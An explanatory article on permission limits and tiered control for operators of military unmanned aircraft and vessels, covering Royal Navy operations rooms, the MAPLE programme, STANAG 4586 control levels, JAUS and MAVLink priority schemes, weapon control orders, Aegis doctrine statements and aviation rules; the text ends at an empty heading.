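# Permission limits on operators of military unmanned systems, and tiered control in operations rooms

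## Operators, aircraft and sensors in an operations room

A permission limit is a rule, set before a task begins, limiting which functions of an unmanned vehicle the holder of a given post may command. Armed forces need such rules because an unmanned aircraft, boat or submarine can take instructions from several people in different places, and few of them have the training or the authority to give every instruction. Tiered control is an arrangement in which permissions rise in steps, from watching the vehicle's video to full control.

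Suppose a frigate has a small unmanned aircraft flying some miles ahead of it. In the operations room, the compartment from which the crew directs the ship's sensors, weapons and off-board vehicles, a watchkeeper (a person on duty at a post for a set period) sees a radar contact that nobody has identified. The rule for that post might permit the watchkeeper to slew the aircraft's camera, which means turning it to point at the contact, for a few seconds. The camera then goes back to whoever was using it. The same rule forbids the watchkeeper to change the aircraft's course, height or speed, to hold on to the camera when the time is up, or to use any laser or weapon on board. If the camera cannot see the contact from where the aircraft is, the watchkeeper has to ask somebody else to move the aircraft. This rule is an invented example, but designers of real systems have to settle every point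 in it. (Watchkeeper with a capital W is a British Army unmanned aircraft and has nothing to do with the post.)

### Posts on the ship, crew for the aircraft

A Royal Navy ship's commanding officer is responsible for everything the ship does. The principal warfare officer directs the fight from the operations room on the commanding officer's behalf and within the commanding officer's orders. At the consoles, one watchkeeper compiles the picture of surface contacts, another compiles the air picture, and another runs a particular sensor or weapon. Aircraft controllers guide aircraft by radio and keep them clear of each other. A controller can send a helicopter somewhere without touching its controls, which is probably the closest thing in the traditional operations room to directing an unmanned aircraft.

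A group of ships has further posts above these. McIntyre, Astle and Biggs, in *Integrating maritime autonomous systems (MAS) into the future force*, name an officer in tactical command, separate commanders for air, surface and submarine warfare, and a helicopter coordinator. In early 2022 their team ran an experiment on which of these people could allocate unmanned vehicles among the ships. They called the job maritime autonomous system coordinator but had not settled who would do it. One of their hypotheses was that the officer in tactical command could not do it with existing equipment.

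An unmanned aircraft has its own crew. A pilot, or vehicle operator, controls the flight path, often by setting waypoints. A payload operator controls the camera, radar or other equipment. An aircraft commander is responsible for the whole flight, and on many types of aircraft the pilot is also the commander. Large aircraft may have two crews, one near the runway for launch and recovery and another for the mission, perhaps on a different continent.

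The Royal Navy has already used separate groups of people to direct an unmanned aircraft and to fly it. Its ScanEagle, a 22-kilogram surveillance aircraft, operated from Type 23 frigates under a contract due to end in 2017. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication since archived, members of 700X Naval Air Squadron directed the operations while civilian contractors flew and maintained the aircraft.

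### Airframe, payload, weapon and link

An unmanned aircraft has four parts that different people can control. The airframe is the part that flies. The payload is the equipment it carries for its task, such as a camera or a radar. The third part, the weapon, is strictly speaking also a payload, but separate rules apply to it. The data link is the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and pictures back. NATO's five levels of interoperability grade how many of these parts a control station can receive data from or command.

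Whoever reassigns the link to an unmanned aircraft can take control away from everyone else at once, yet the link is easy to overlook because it is neither a sensor nor a weapon. The Ministry of Defence pointed out that a connection failure that would only spoil a manned aircraft's mission may threaten the safety of an unmanned one. Most unmanned aircraft therefore have a lost-link procedure, such as circling or climbing to regain the signal, or flying home.

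Some aircraft separate control of the airframe from control of the payload fairly cleanly. The Royal Air Force's Reaper has a separate nose camera to help the pilot fly, so the sensor operator can point the main sensors elsewhere without taking away the pilot's view. On an aircraft with only one camera, pointing it elsewhere can take away a view the pilot needs.

Control of the vehicle, its payload and weapons can also overlap, which matters for anyone writing rules. The Army's Watchkeeper carries a laser that can measure the range to a target or mark it for a weapon fired from somewhere else, so a command to the payload may be a step in an attack. *Realising the Integrated Operating Concept 25*, by Smith, Ker and colleagues, describes a British demonstration of harbour and ship protection in which an operator sent commands to the payload, which then manoeuvred the vehicle carrying it into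 position before releasing a net to catch an underwater vehicle or a line to stop a surface one. An operator with permission to command only the payload would therefore have moved the whole vehicle.

Aircraft are likely to position themselves more often in future. In *Towards deployment*, a paper on British naval command software, Smith, Astle and Biggs report that positioning the vehicle is increasingly automated, while the commands people give to payloads are growing richer. They also note that an aircraft may carry several payloads, such as a camera and a communications relay, and that moving it for a better view could cut off the ships that depend on the relay. A rule against flying the aircraft restricts a watchkeeper less if the aircraft will move itself to satisfy the watchkeeper's request for a picture.

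### Which person, and how much machine

That last difficulty comes from confusing who may command a function with how much the machine may do without human approval, which is called its level of autonomy.

An operator's permissions and the system's level of autonomy can vary independently. A watchkeeper with permission to use the camera might steer it by hand, or might select a radar contact and let software keep the camera on it. The second method involves more autonomy under the same permission. Control of the camera could also pass from the payload operator to the watchkeeper without any change to the software. An order that reads "watchkeepers may not alter course" restricts the watchkeepers but leaves open whether the aircraft may alter its own course to keep the contact in view.

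The level of autonomy can change during a task. Smith and Biggs, in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems*, call autonomy adaptable when a person decides the level and adaptive when the machine decides it within bounds that people have set. A busy operator who hands the tracking of a contact to software is using adaptable autonomy. If the software detects that the operator is overloaded and takes over the tracking unprompted, the autonomy is adaptive. The terms are easy to confuse, and Smith and Biggs themselves at one point mistakenly write "fully adaptable" for a system that changes its level without reference to the operator.

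The questions overlap when the level of autonomy changes, because changing it is itself a function that somebody needs permission to perform. With adaptive autonomy, somebody has to set the bounds beforehand.

The Ministry of Defence's 2017 definitions distinguish an automated system, which follows predefined rules and gives predictable results, from an autonomous one, which understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action. By that standard, much of what manufacturers sold as autonomous was only automated.

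### Why the limits come first, and what they cost

Armed forces mostly decide in advance who may control an unmanned aircraft, rather than letting people sort it out among themselves as events unfold. One reason is that operators must be qualified to fly. British military rules in 2017 required anyone flying or operating a remotely piloted aircraft to hold a flying badge or an approved operator's qualification, together with a certificate for the particular type. A watchkeeper at a radar console normally has neither, and would still be unqualified in an emergency. The aircraft may also have only a limited clearance to fly. Few remotely piloted aircraft at that date met any defined airworthiness standard, and the Watchkeeper aircraft was the first British one with full certification to the standards for manned military aircraft.

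A pilot on the ground or in a ship cannot see other aircraft from a cockpit, and in 2017 no aircraft in the British unmanned fleet had an accredited system for sensing and avoiding them. Beyond the operator's sight, unmanned aircraft had to fly in segregated airspace, a block reserved for them with strict control over who enters. An unplanned turn could take the aircraft out of its block and towards the ship's own helicopter. Moving the camera carries no such danger, at least while the aircraft holds its course, and this is the main reason why a rule might let a watchkeeper control the camera but not the aircraft's course.

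Accountability also depends on knowing in advance who can do what. The Ministry of Defence says legal responsibility for a military activity may lie with the government, with the chain of command, and with "the last person to issue the command" authorising it. If five consoles can all turn on the same laser, an investigator has to work out which person that was. Each extra function also takes up operators' attention. A watchkeeper steering a camera is not watching the radar, and a payload operator whose camera keeps moving unexpectedly has to deal with that too.

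Under these limits, the person who needs the sensor may not be allowed to move it. A watchkeeper without permission to turn the camera must describe the contact to the principal warfare officer or an aircraft controller, who passes the request to the aircraft's crew. The crew's payload operator then has to find the right vessel from a spoken bearing and range. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to mishear. This can be especially frustrating because video is shared far more widely than control, and headquarters staff commonly watch live video from aircraft they cannot steer.

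A reasonable argument for the watchkeeper putting up with this is that aircraft are scarce and a long flight may serve several commanders. The 2017 doctrine discouraged commanders from requesting a particular type of aircraft. They were to request the information they needed and let planners find the best way to get it. Someone glancing at a video feed also cannot tell that the payload operator has spent twenty minutes waiting for a door to open. But the doctrine's advice suits planning over hours or days better than it suits responding to a fast boat closing on a frigate. Allowing the watchkeeper a few seconds of camera time is a compromise, and whether it is a good one depends on how long it takes to go through other people and how much harm a brief interruption does.

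### MAPLE and the Naval Strike Network

Much of the British work on these arrangements comes from the Maritime Autonomous Platform Exploitation (MAPLE) research programme. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) runs it with companies including QinetiQ, BAE Systems, Thales and SeeByte. Its premise, as Smith and Biggs put it in 2019, is that a navy can benefit from unmanned vehicles only if operator workload does not rise. The hope is to "buy back mass" by giving one ship with a squad of vehicles the effect of several ships without them. At the time, running such a squad would have taken multiple operators per vehicle, which no warship could sustain for long. MAPLE aimed to let a single operator in an existing operations room plan, task and manage missions for several vehicles at once.

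The first phase, in 2013 and 2014, was a feasibility study of how to command unmanned vehicles from a ship. The second, which ran to 2016, produced what the team calls the persistent architecture, a reference design of the functions the software must perform and the information they must exchange. In the third phase, the team turned part of the design into a working prototype, ACER, and took it to the Navy's Unmanned Warrior exercise in 2016. The prototype linked vehicles and their payloads to a representative version of the combat management system, the software a warship's crew uses to operate its sensors and weapons.

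Phase four ran from 2017 to 2019, with live trials in Jervis Bay, Australia, and Cardigan Bay, Wales, and simulator experiments on the operators. It added planning tools, a way for one operator to give vehicles new tasks mid-mission, and a policy manager, software that checks actions against rules and blocks them, permits them or refers them to a person. By the end of the phase the team had, by its own count, connected 48 vehicles from 23 organisations to the system. The team acknowledged that it had not designed the prototype for operational use and that the prototype did not meet the Navy's needs for availability and resilience.

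Smith and Biggs, who had built the system they were assessing, concluded that the design could bring many kinds of vehicle together without increasing operator numbers or, "within limits", overloading existing teams. In a footnote, they noted a need for "some rebalancing and reallocation of existing roles". That qualification is important for permission limits, because a ship that keeps the same number of people may still have to reconsider which of them may command what.

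MAPLE's fifth phase began in late 2019. It aimed to write requirements that the Ministry of Defence could use to buy a real system, and to extend a design for one ship to a whole force. The work was split in early 2022. Dstl kept the research, which now focused on groups of ships, swarms, and vehicles carrying weapons or decoys. A Royal Navy programme, the Naval Strike Network, became responsible for getting MAPLE's results into the fleet.

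That programme had started in January 2021 with the aim of integrating MAPLE into a warship, beginning with a Type 23 frigate. Scott (2021) reported in September that the Navy intended the network to be the information backbone of a more dispersed fleet. Its first tranche included security software to inspect data passing between a ship's highly classified combat system and the less classified control stations for unmanned vehicles. Any watchkeeper's camera command would have to cross that boundary.

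The aim then became more abstract. In a notice to industry, the Royal Navy (2023) named the main product as a design authority, a body to manage a set of "NSN Ready" standards for other programmes to follow. Actual command systems would be funded only "where appropriate, feasible, and affordable". The programme's director, Lieutenant Colonel Mike Macdonald, similarly told an audience that the Naval Strike Network is a digital architecture, "not a traditional System or a Network", and that the connected force it should make possible is called Strike Net (Macdonald, *Naval Strike Network*). By May 2024 Bill Biggs, a long-standing MAPLE leader then working in defence procurement, was listing "a lack of ownership & focus" for enabling elements such as the Naval Strike Network among the problems to fix (Biggs (2024), *Accelerating the deployment of MAS*).

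The status of Macdonald's Strike Net programme in 2026 is unclear. The Navy does not appear to have announced that a system of that name is in service on any warship. The Royal Navy (2025) reported a trial of tactical communications on "Strike Net" that did not rely on satellites, though the link to Macdonald's programme rests on the shared name. Work on the same problem has also continued under other names. In May the Royal Navy (2026) described a trial of uncrewed boats, drones and data tools working over a mesh network, where each vehicle can relay messages for the others. Forces News, in *Royal Navy building integrated system to keep comms flowing when traffic's jammed*, described the technology as still experimental and reported an order for 20 uncrewed vessels.

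Uncrewed vehicles seem to be arriving faster than the arrangements for commanding them together. *Hybrid Navy*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that the Navy could buy uncrewed craft one type at a time, as it has always bought ships, and neglect the software and data that connect them. In September, the Ministry of Defence and its maritime regulator were still working out how to classify and regulate uncrewed surface vessels (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). Two months later, the Navy commissioned its first autonomous squadron, which is to operate such vessels on front-line missions (Singsit, 2026, *Royal Navy launches first autonomous squadron for front-line operations*).

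## What interface standards let each control station do

A captain can order that a watchkeeper may turn the camera but not fly the aircraft. This works only if the ship's equipment lets one console control the camera while another flies the aircraft. NATO's main standard for this is STANAG 4586 (a STANAG is a standardization agreement, which member countries agree to follow in whole or in part). It sets out the messages that pass between unmanned aircraft and their control stations and defines the five levels of interoperability.

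In a draft of the standard's third edition, NATO describes most unmanned aircraft systems as "stove pipes", each with its own data link, message formats and control station. The standard addresses this with a common set of messages. Every control station has a standard core that uses these messages, and software called the vehicle specific module converts them into the aircraft's own format. The module also grants or refuses a station's request for control. The aircraft's manufacturer generally supplies the module, which may run on the ground, on the aircraft, or split between the two. NATO may have changed details of the messages before it issued the third edition, and again in the fourth.

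### The five levels

| Level | What the control station can do | What this would mean on the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive or pass on sensor data indirectly | Watch video that the aircraft's crew relays |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | Pick up the video with the ship's own antenna |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | Turn the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Change course, height or speed |
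| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Launch the aircraft and bring it back |

The scale is older than the standard. *Interoperability Levels*, a slide from a NATO briefing of about 1999, briefly lists the same five levels. So does *Levels of UAV Access/Control*, a slide of about the same date on the lessons of the Kosovo campaign. On both slides, each level from the third upwards includes the one below it, so a station at level 4 controlled both the flight path and the payload.

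NATO issued the standard in April 2004 and revised it in November 2007, November 2012 and April 2017, according to a catalogue entry for the third edition, NATO (2012). The catalogue now marks that edition as inactive. NATO drafted the third edition by modifying the second edition's definitions to allow more ways to operate. In the draft, the levels are independent of one another. Level 4 covers only the aircraft, so a station that also runs the camera holds both levels 3 and 4.

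Under the 1999 scheme, a pilot at level 4 automatically controls the camera, but under the later one somebody else can control it while the pilot flies the aircraft. An order that gives a post "level 4" therefore means something different depending on which scheme its author was using. The word "level" also no longer fits well, since neither level 3 nor level 4 includes the other.

The draft also divides the levels more finely than the table shows. A station may have permission to monitor a function, to control it, or both. If an aircraft carries several payloads on numbered mounts, a station can have level 3 for one mount and no access to another. Levels also depend on the equipment. One station may have level 2 for a camera and another level 2 for a radar, and they may be unable to use each other's data. A precise description of a watchkeeper's access would therefore be something like "level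 3, control, the camera on mount 1".

Level 5 is the least standardised because launch and recovery differ so much between aircraft that NATO wrote no dedicated messages for them. The general flight commands include modes for launching and for landing automatically, but manufacturers have to supply anything more complicated themselves.

### The camera-only permission

Permission to turn only the camera belongs at level 3. A station with control of the camera's mount can send a Payload Steering Command, which sets the camera's direction, zoom and turning speed, or gives it a latitude and longitude to stay pointed at. The Vehicle Steering Command, which changes the aircraft's height, heading and speed, belongs to level 4. The draft requires a control station to filter out any message that does not apply at its current level. So the standard supports the main division in the frigate's rule,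 between pointing the camera and flying the aircraft.

The standard does less well with the laser. The rule in the example forbids the watchkeeper to use any laser on board, but at level 3 the message that switches a camera between colour and black-and-white also has fields for arming and firing a target-marking laser. A station requests a payload by choosing from a list of types that includes cameras, radars, communications relays and payload bay doors. The list has no separate entry for lasers, though manufacturers can add types. If the laser shares a turret with the camera, as it often does, a station that receives the turret may well receive both.

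The module can report that it does not support a particular field. NATO provided this feature to describe what the equipment can do, though an engineer might use it to hide the laser from one station. A navy that wants the watchkeeper to have the camera without the laser would do better to block the laser command in the ship's own software, which can attach conditions that the five levels lack.

Weapons commands are also at level 3 because a weapon counts as a payload, and the scale does not rank commands by danger. A weapon usually hangs from a different mount than the camera, so a station can be given control of the camera's mount and refused the weapon's. However, an order granting "level 3" without naming the mount would be careless.

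A watchkeeper with only level 3 control may be able to influence the aircraft's course without any message breaking a rule. One of the flight modes that a level 4 station can select is called "Slave to Sensor". The draft lists it with little explanation, but the name suggests that the aircraft steers according to where the sensor is pointing. If so, a pilot who selected this mode and then lent the camera to the watchkeeper would also be giving the watchkeeper influence over the course.

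NATO treats the radio terminal on board the aircraft as part of the aircraft, but lets manufacturers decide whether a level 3 station may control it. It recommends that whoever is flying the aircraft should control at least one terminal.

### Asking for control, and losing it

Suppose an aircraft's crew are flying it and using its camera from one control station, and the operations room has a second station on the same network. Each station, aircraft, data link and module has an identification number, made up of a country code, a code for the type of component and a serial number that the country assigns. Each message includes the sender's and recipient's numbers. The second station could then borrow the camera as follows.

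1. The operations room's station broadcasts a CUCS Authorisation Request, which is message 1 in the standard. (CUCS stands for core UAV control system, the standard part of the station.) The broadcast asks what is available.
2. If the module recognises the sender's number as that of an authorised station, it replies with a VSM Authorisation Response, message 2, for each aircraft or payload it could offer. (VSM is the vehicle specific module.)
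3. The operations room's station sends message 1 again, now asking for level 3, for control as well as monitoring, and for the camera on a particular mount.
4. The module finds that the crew's station already controls the camera, and refuses.
5. The crew's station sends its own message 1 with the mode set to "relinquish". The operations room asks once more, and this time the module grants the request.
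6. When the watchkeeper has finished, the operations room's station relinquishes the camera and the crew's station asks for it back.

A station must make a separate request for the aircraft and for each payload mount. The response has separate fields for the access the station is authorised to have and the access the module has granted. Other stations on the network may listen to the responses to track which station controls what.

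The exchange could be slow compared with a loan of a few seconds. The draft allows up to two seconds between an operator's input and the request leaving the control station. In the worst case, one station's relinquishment and the other's request would together take four seconds to leave the stations, before the camera had moved. Real equipment may be much faster. Once a station has the camera, the limit for steering it is a fifth of a second. NATO sets no maximum for the whole exchange between station and module.

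A station keeps control of the aircraft until it relinquishes it, breaks the connection, or loses it to an override. To override, another station sends the same message 1 with the mode set to "override". According to the draft's description of the request, this works only if the station in control is not also asserting override, but according to its description of the response, the module refuses a second station unless that station commands an override. An implementer would have to reconcile the two passages, because they conflict when both stations assert override.

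Neither passage ranks the stations. Message 1 has no field for the sender's authority or seniority, and the sender can choose "override" as a value. Someone has to decide, outside the exchange, which consoles should have an override button. If the watchkeeper's console has one, the watchkeeper could take the camera from a payload operator mid-task.

The draft does give the station flying the aircraft a form of priority, since a station that controls only a payload loses it when the flying station specifically requests it. The pilot's station can therefore recover a camera without waiting for the watchkeeper to finish, a useful safeguard when the aircraft has only one. The rule also shortens the loan described above, because the crew could take the camera back at step 6 without the operations room's cooperation.

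Moving the aircraft from one radio link to another takes more work. Some aircraft have a single directional antenna, which must turn from the old control station towards the new one. For these, the standard has a further message that gives the acquiring station's identity, its antenna's position, the frequencies to use and a time limit for the change. A station can tell the module to wait for this message before acting on its request for control. A Handover Status Report then gives the handover's status as not requested, in progress, successful or failed. Lending a camera across a ship's own network need not involve these steps, because the aircraft can stay on the same link.

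### Rank in JAUS and MAVLink

Two other schemes deal more directly with which controller has priority. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) grew out of American military work on ground robots, and the engineering body SAE International now publishes its standards. MAVLink is an open message protocol widely used on small drones. The details of both may have changed since about 2024.

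In JAUS, a component requests exclusive control of a function by sending an authority code, a number from 0 to 255. The access control service gives control to the requester with the highest code, so it refuses a new request unless its code is higher than the current controller's. The current controller also loses control if it fails to renew its request before a time-out.

If the payload operator's console on the frigate had a code of 100, a watchkeeper's console with a code of 50 could never interrupt it, while one with a code of 150 always could. A single fixed code cannot produce the arrangement in the example, where the watchkeeper may interrupt for a few seconds and must then give the camera back. The time-out does not help much either, because it is meant to free a function when the controller has gone silent, and a working console can renew its request indefinitely.

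MAVLink's scheme applies to the gimbal, the motorised mount that points a camera. Software called the gimbal manager records which component has primary control and which has secondary control, and ignores commands from any other. The protocol lets each implementer decide how to combine the two controllers' commands. One drone might let the secondary controller nudge the camera while the primary controller tracks a target, and another might ignore the secondary controller until the primary one stops.

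A component can also make itself the primary controller without the consent of the current one. MAVLink's documentation relies on ground stations to ask their users before taking the gimbal away from an automatic mission. That may be enough for a hobbyist who owns both the drone and the ground station. It would be weak protection on a warship, where the two controllers may have different commanders and tasks.

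Of the three standards, STANAG 4586 is the most useful for separating control of the camera from control of the aircraft, and JAUS is the clearest about which controller has priority when two request the same thing. All three identify equipment in their requests for control, so a console's number stays the same when the watch changes and a different person takes over.

### Person, training, time, place and purpose

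The first of several gaps between a grant of control and a permission limit is that the authorisation messages in STANAG 4586 have no field for the operator's name, rank or post. Several consoles may also share one control station, and the aircraft's module then receives the same identification number whichever console sent the command. If an order distinguishes between the surface picture compiler and the principal warfare officer, the ship has to enforce the distinction before the message leaves the control station.

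NATO's *STANAG 4586 (ED. 3), STANDARDIZATION AGREEMENT* (2012) states in its aim paragraph that it does not address operators' proficiency or define the concept of operations needed for full interoperability. A concept of operations describes how a commander intends to use a system and who does what. Levels 3 to 5 assume a concept that allows someone outside the aircraft's own unit to operate the aircraft or its payload. Somebody therefore still has to decide whether a watchkeeper may control the camera.

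In the draft, NATO says guidelines are needed on the minimum proficiency for operating a given aircraft at each level, but places them outside the standard's scope. The draft repeatedly refers to a "qualified" operator, but the module cannot check qualifications from an authorisation request. It would grant use of the camera to an unqualified person at the right console.

The request also has no field for how long the station may keep control. The closest feature is a set of messages for scheduling activities. A planner can use them to specify, for instance, that the camera should turn between ten and twenty seconds after the aircraft reaches a waypoint. That time limit applies only to the planned camera movement, so other software or another person would have to end a watchkeeper's control after ten seconds.

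The standard offers some control over where the camera may point. Its Area Definition message lets a control station draw a polygon with three to sixteen corners, set upper and lower heights and start and end times, and mark it as a "no collection" area. Other types of area keep the aircraft out, keep it in, or forbid it to transmit. The module can report that an area has prevented it from performing an autonomous activity. It is less clear that a "no collection" area would stop a person from manually pointing the camera into it. The message also has no field for limiting the restriction to one operator, so a navy could not use it to stop the watchkeeper from filming a stretch of coast that the payload operator is allowed to film.

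The messages also do not record why the operator wants the camera. A command to look at a certain latitude and longitude is the same whether the operator is identifying a fast boat or looking at a yacht out of curiosity. An order can limit the camera to identifying radar contacts, but to check that the operator obeyed, somebody would have to compare the camera's movements with the radar contacts at the time.

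NATO's engineers wrote the standard to make aircraft and control stations work together, and acknowledged that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". A manufacturer's claim that its product supports level 3 is good evidence that the equipment can give a second station control of a payload. However, countries may implement the standard only in part, and the drafters expected that safety regulators would still have to certify a combination of one country's aircraft with another's control station. The claim is not evidence that a navy lets its watchkeepers take control of the camera, or that crews manage the exchange well under pressure. Evidence of that has to come from trials in which crews handed levels of control to each other.

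### STANAG 4817

STANAG 4586 covers aircraft, but a frigate may also direct unmanned boats and submarines. NATO has been developing a newer standard, STANAG 4817, to bring these vehicles into a common system of command. The defence publisher Janes reported in *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (October 2025) that the standard was in its final stages of development before prospective ratification. It is unclear whether NATO ratified it in 2026.

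Janes describes the standard mainly as one for underwater vehicles, but says it also supports unmanned operations in all domains, from NATO's high-level command structures down to the control stations of individual vehicles. It began as an architecture for high-level command, and its developers later added the reports that vehicles send back and the tasks that people send them. Brett Steadman, who chairs the team responsible for it, told Janes that it provides "standardised interfaces at multiple C2 [command and control] layers".

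NATO tested parts of the standard in Task Force X Baltic, an experiment with unmanned vessels that began in June 2025. Surface and underwater vehicles used the standard's message formats to report their positions and the contacts they had found. The reports fed into a common picture, which NATO distributed to different headquarters and units. The experiment tested information sharing, which is closer to the lower levels of STANAG 4586 than to handing over control of a camera.

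Janes' account mentions tasking, but not transfer of control, override or any equivalent of the five levels. Tasking could matter just as much to the watchkeeper, who may not need to control the camera if they can send the vehicle's control station a standard request to look at a contact. The vehicle's own crew, or software acting for them, would decide whether to accept the task and how to carry it out. That would avoid having an unqualified person steer the camera, but the watchkeeper would again have to wait for someone else to act.

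## What orders, doctrine and airworthiness rules let each role do

An interface standard can separate the camera from the flight controls, but a navy still has to decide who may use each. Navies have made similar decisions about weapons and radars for decades, and officers writing a permission limit for an unmanned aircraft can borrow from those decisions. They also have to obey aviation rules on who may fly and, if the aircraft is armed, government policies on autonomous weapons.

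### Hold, tight and free

A weapon control order sets how certain operators of air defence weapons must be about a target before they fire. American and NATO forces use three such orders.

| Order | What the operator may fire at | An aircraft that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only a target that is attacking, or one that a commander has ordered the operator to engage | Do not fire, except in self-defence or on a direct order |
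| Weapons tight | A target that the crew has positively identified as hostile | Do not fire, except in self-defence |
| Weapons free | Any target that the crew has not positively identified as friendly | May fire, if the rules of engagement allow it |

Under weapons tight, an operator needs evidence that an aircraft is hostile before firing, whereas under weapons free the operator may fire if nobody has shown it to be friendly. The rules of engagement, which are directions from governments and senior commanders on when a force may fight, still apply under all three orders. A separate emergency order, "hold fire", stops an engagement already under way. American naval forces say "weapons safe" instead of "weapons hold", which is harder to confuse with "hold fire".

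The commander responsible for air defence normally sets the order, and can set different ones for different areas or kinds of target. A crew might be at weapons free against missiles and weapons tight against aircraft. Under US Army doctrine, a lower commander can impose a stricter order than the one in force but not a looser one. An operator may therefore gain or lose permission to fire within a minute, at the same console and with the same training. A grant of control under STANAG 4586 does not by itself change with events around the ship, because it depends on which station has asked for the camera.

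Ships have comparable rules for sensors. An emission control plan lists which radars, sonars and radios each ship may switch on, because an enemy can detect the transmissions. A radar operator who knows how to use the set may still need permission to transmit. A camera emits no signal when it is used to look, but the ship may have to transmit to turn it. A watchkeeper's permission to use the camera could therefore lapse whenever the ship stops transmitting.

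These orders state exactly what an operator may do, but they are poor evidence of how operators behave. An operator may have only a radar track, a transponder reply and perhaps a radio call with which to identify an aircraft positively, and only seconds to weigh them. The definition of positive identification does not show how well frightened people do this.

### Command by negation

Under command by negation, a subordinate acts without asking, and the superior steps in only to stop or change the action. The US Navy uses this method in groups of ships. The officer in tactical command gives the air defence commander a mission and general guidance. The air defence commander positions ships, directs fighters and engages targets within that guidance, while the officer in tactical command follows the reports and can overrule any decision. A subordinate may also announce a plan with the abbreviation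 UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed", and carry it out if no answer comes.

This saves the time a request and reply would take, and it lets ships keep fighting when their radios fail. The disadvantage is that the subordinate goes ahead if the superior is silent, even though the superior may be busy with something else or may never have received the message. The veto works only if the superior hears of the action in time, understands it and can still stop it.

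This method suits borrowing a camera. If a watchkeeper announces a ten-second loan and the payload operator does not object, a mistake usually loses only ten seconds of video, although a target the operator was following could disappear in that time. A missile fired by mistake is much harder to put right, but waiting for consent during a missile attack could mean losing the ship. Designers of air defence systems have therefore given crews the option of a similar arrangement, in which a machine acts unless the crew objects.

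### Doctrine statements in Aegis

Aegis is the American combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy uses it on cruisers and destroyers, and several allied navies have it too. An Aegis doctrine statement is a rule that the crew enters into the computer in advance, specifying a condition and what the system should do when a radar contact meets it. This differs from the usual military meaning of "doctrine", which is published guidance on how to fight.

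To take an invented example, a statement might cover any contact that sends no friendly transponder reply, flies below 1,000 feet and approaches the ship at more than 600 knots from within 15 miles. The computer compares each contact with the active statements as the radar updates the contact's position. When it finds a match, it may assign the contact an identity, alert an operator, prepare an engagement for an operator to approve, or fire, depending on the kind of statement.

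Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes four settings for engagements in the book *Army of None* (2018):

- In manual mode, a person carries out the engagement directly.
- Semi-Auto statements let the system work out how to engage a contact, but a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM statements automate more of the process, though a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. (SM stands for Standard Missile.)
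- Auto-Special statements let the system fire at any contact that meets the conditions. A person can stop the engagement but does not have to approve it.

The names are a poor guide to the permissions, since "Auto SM" still requires a human decision and "Auto-Special" does not. Auto-Special is a form of command by negation in which the computer fires unless a human objects, and the human may have only seconds to do so. The crew's main decision about whether to fire therefore comes earlier, when they choose the height, speed and range in the statement and activate it.

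That decision belongs to the commanding officer. The tactical action officer, roughly the American equivalent of a principal warfare officer, can fight the ship under authority delegated by the commanding officer. Console operators enter, activate and cancel statements on these officers' orders. The US Navy does not publish a full list of what each console can do, and standing orders probably differ between ships. Scharre also describes a physical key, the fire inhibit switch, which somebody must turn before the ship's weapons can fire. Turning it back prevents further launches, whichever statements are active.

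A nervous operator who cancels Auto-Special during a real attack may leave the ship undefended, which weakens the intuitive case for letting more people stop an automatic engagement than start one. A published list of modes also doesn't show whether a tired crew remembers which statements are active. Misunderstandings of this kind have contributed to accidents with automatic weapon modes.

### Who may fly

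Weapon control orders and doctrine statements change with the tactical situation, but aviation rules mostly do not. A regulator decides months or years in advance what kind of person may control a given aircraft, and a captain cannot waive that requirement just because a contact looks suspicious.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) sorts uncrewed aircraft into categories by risk. The lowest, the Open category, is subdivided into flying over people, close to people and far from people. The Specific category, split into S1 and S2, is next, followed by the Certified category. The MAA consulted on draft amendments, *Regulations for Open category and Specific S1 sub-category Uncrewed Air Systems*, until 2 May 2025, so the final wording may differ.

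One of the draft articles, RA 1031, covers civilian organisations that fly aircraft on the military register. It could matter to a warship because, as the ScanEagle contract showed, the people flying a ship's aircraft may be contractors. A contractor needs an approval certificate before any flight and may operate only within the certificate's scope. Everyone directly involved in flight and ground operations must be qualified and trained for their duties. A contractor with only this basic approval may not fly aircraft in the S2 or Certified categories.

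The draft also requires the contractor to name an accountable manager, whom the MAA interviews and endorses in writing. This manager must have the authority to make decisions about uncrewed flying without going to a superior. If the manager finds a risk to life that the organisation cannot show to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the manager should stop the flying. For all but the lowest-risk operations, the manager also nominates a post-holder for flight operations. On a frigate with a contractor's aircraft, someone outside the Navy's chain of command could therefore have the power and the duty to end a flight that the captain wants to continue.

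Under a parallel set of controls, military crews need currency (recent enough practice on the aircraft) as well as the qualifications described earlier. An authorising officer approves each flight and names the aircraft commander. A watchkeeper who qualified on the aircraft three years ago, in a previous post, may therefore have no permission to fly it today.

The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107, the civil rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), is a useful American comparison. The American armed services have their own flying rules, but Part 107 covers the same matters more briefly. In 2025, it required each flight to have a remote pilot in command who held a certificate and had trained within the previous 24 months. That pilot was directly responsible for the flight and had the final say over it.

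Part 107 also lets someone without a certificate fly the aircraft if the pilot in command supervises directly and can take over immediately. A similar rule on a warship would allow a level between full control and none, in which an unqualified watchkeeper flies the aircraft while a qualified pilot stands ready to take over. The pilot could do no other work during that time. Part 107 does not require a certificate for someone who only operates the camera. The MAA's draft is broader, since a watchkeeper who turns the camera could well count as directly involved in flight operations and so need suitable training.

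The two regulators also differ over how many aircraft one person may control. Part 107 limits a person to one at a time, although operators can apply for a waiver, as companies do for drone light shows. According to the MAA's summary, its draft would reduce restrictions on swarming, armed aircraft and dropping materiel, and would let S1 aircraft fly more than two kilometres from the remote pilot. A strict limit of one aircraft per person would rule out the MAPLE programme's aim of having a single operator run several vehicles, unless the regulator accepted that the software was flying them and the operator was only assigning tasks.

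### Directive 3000.09

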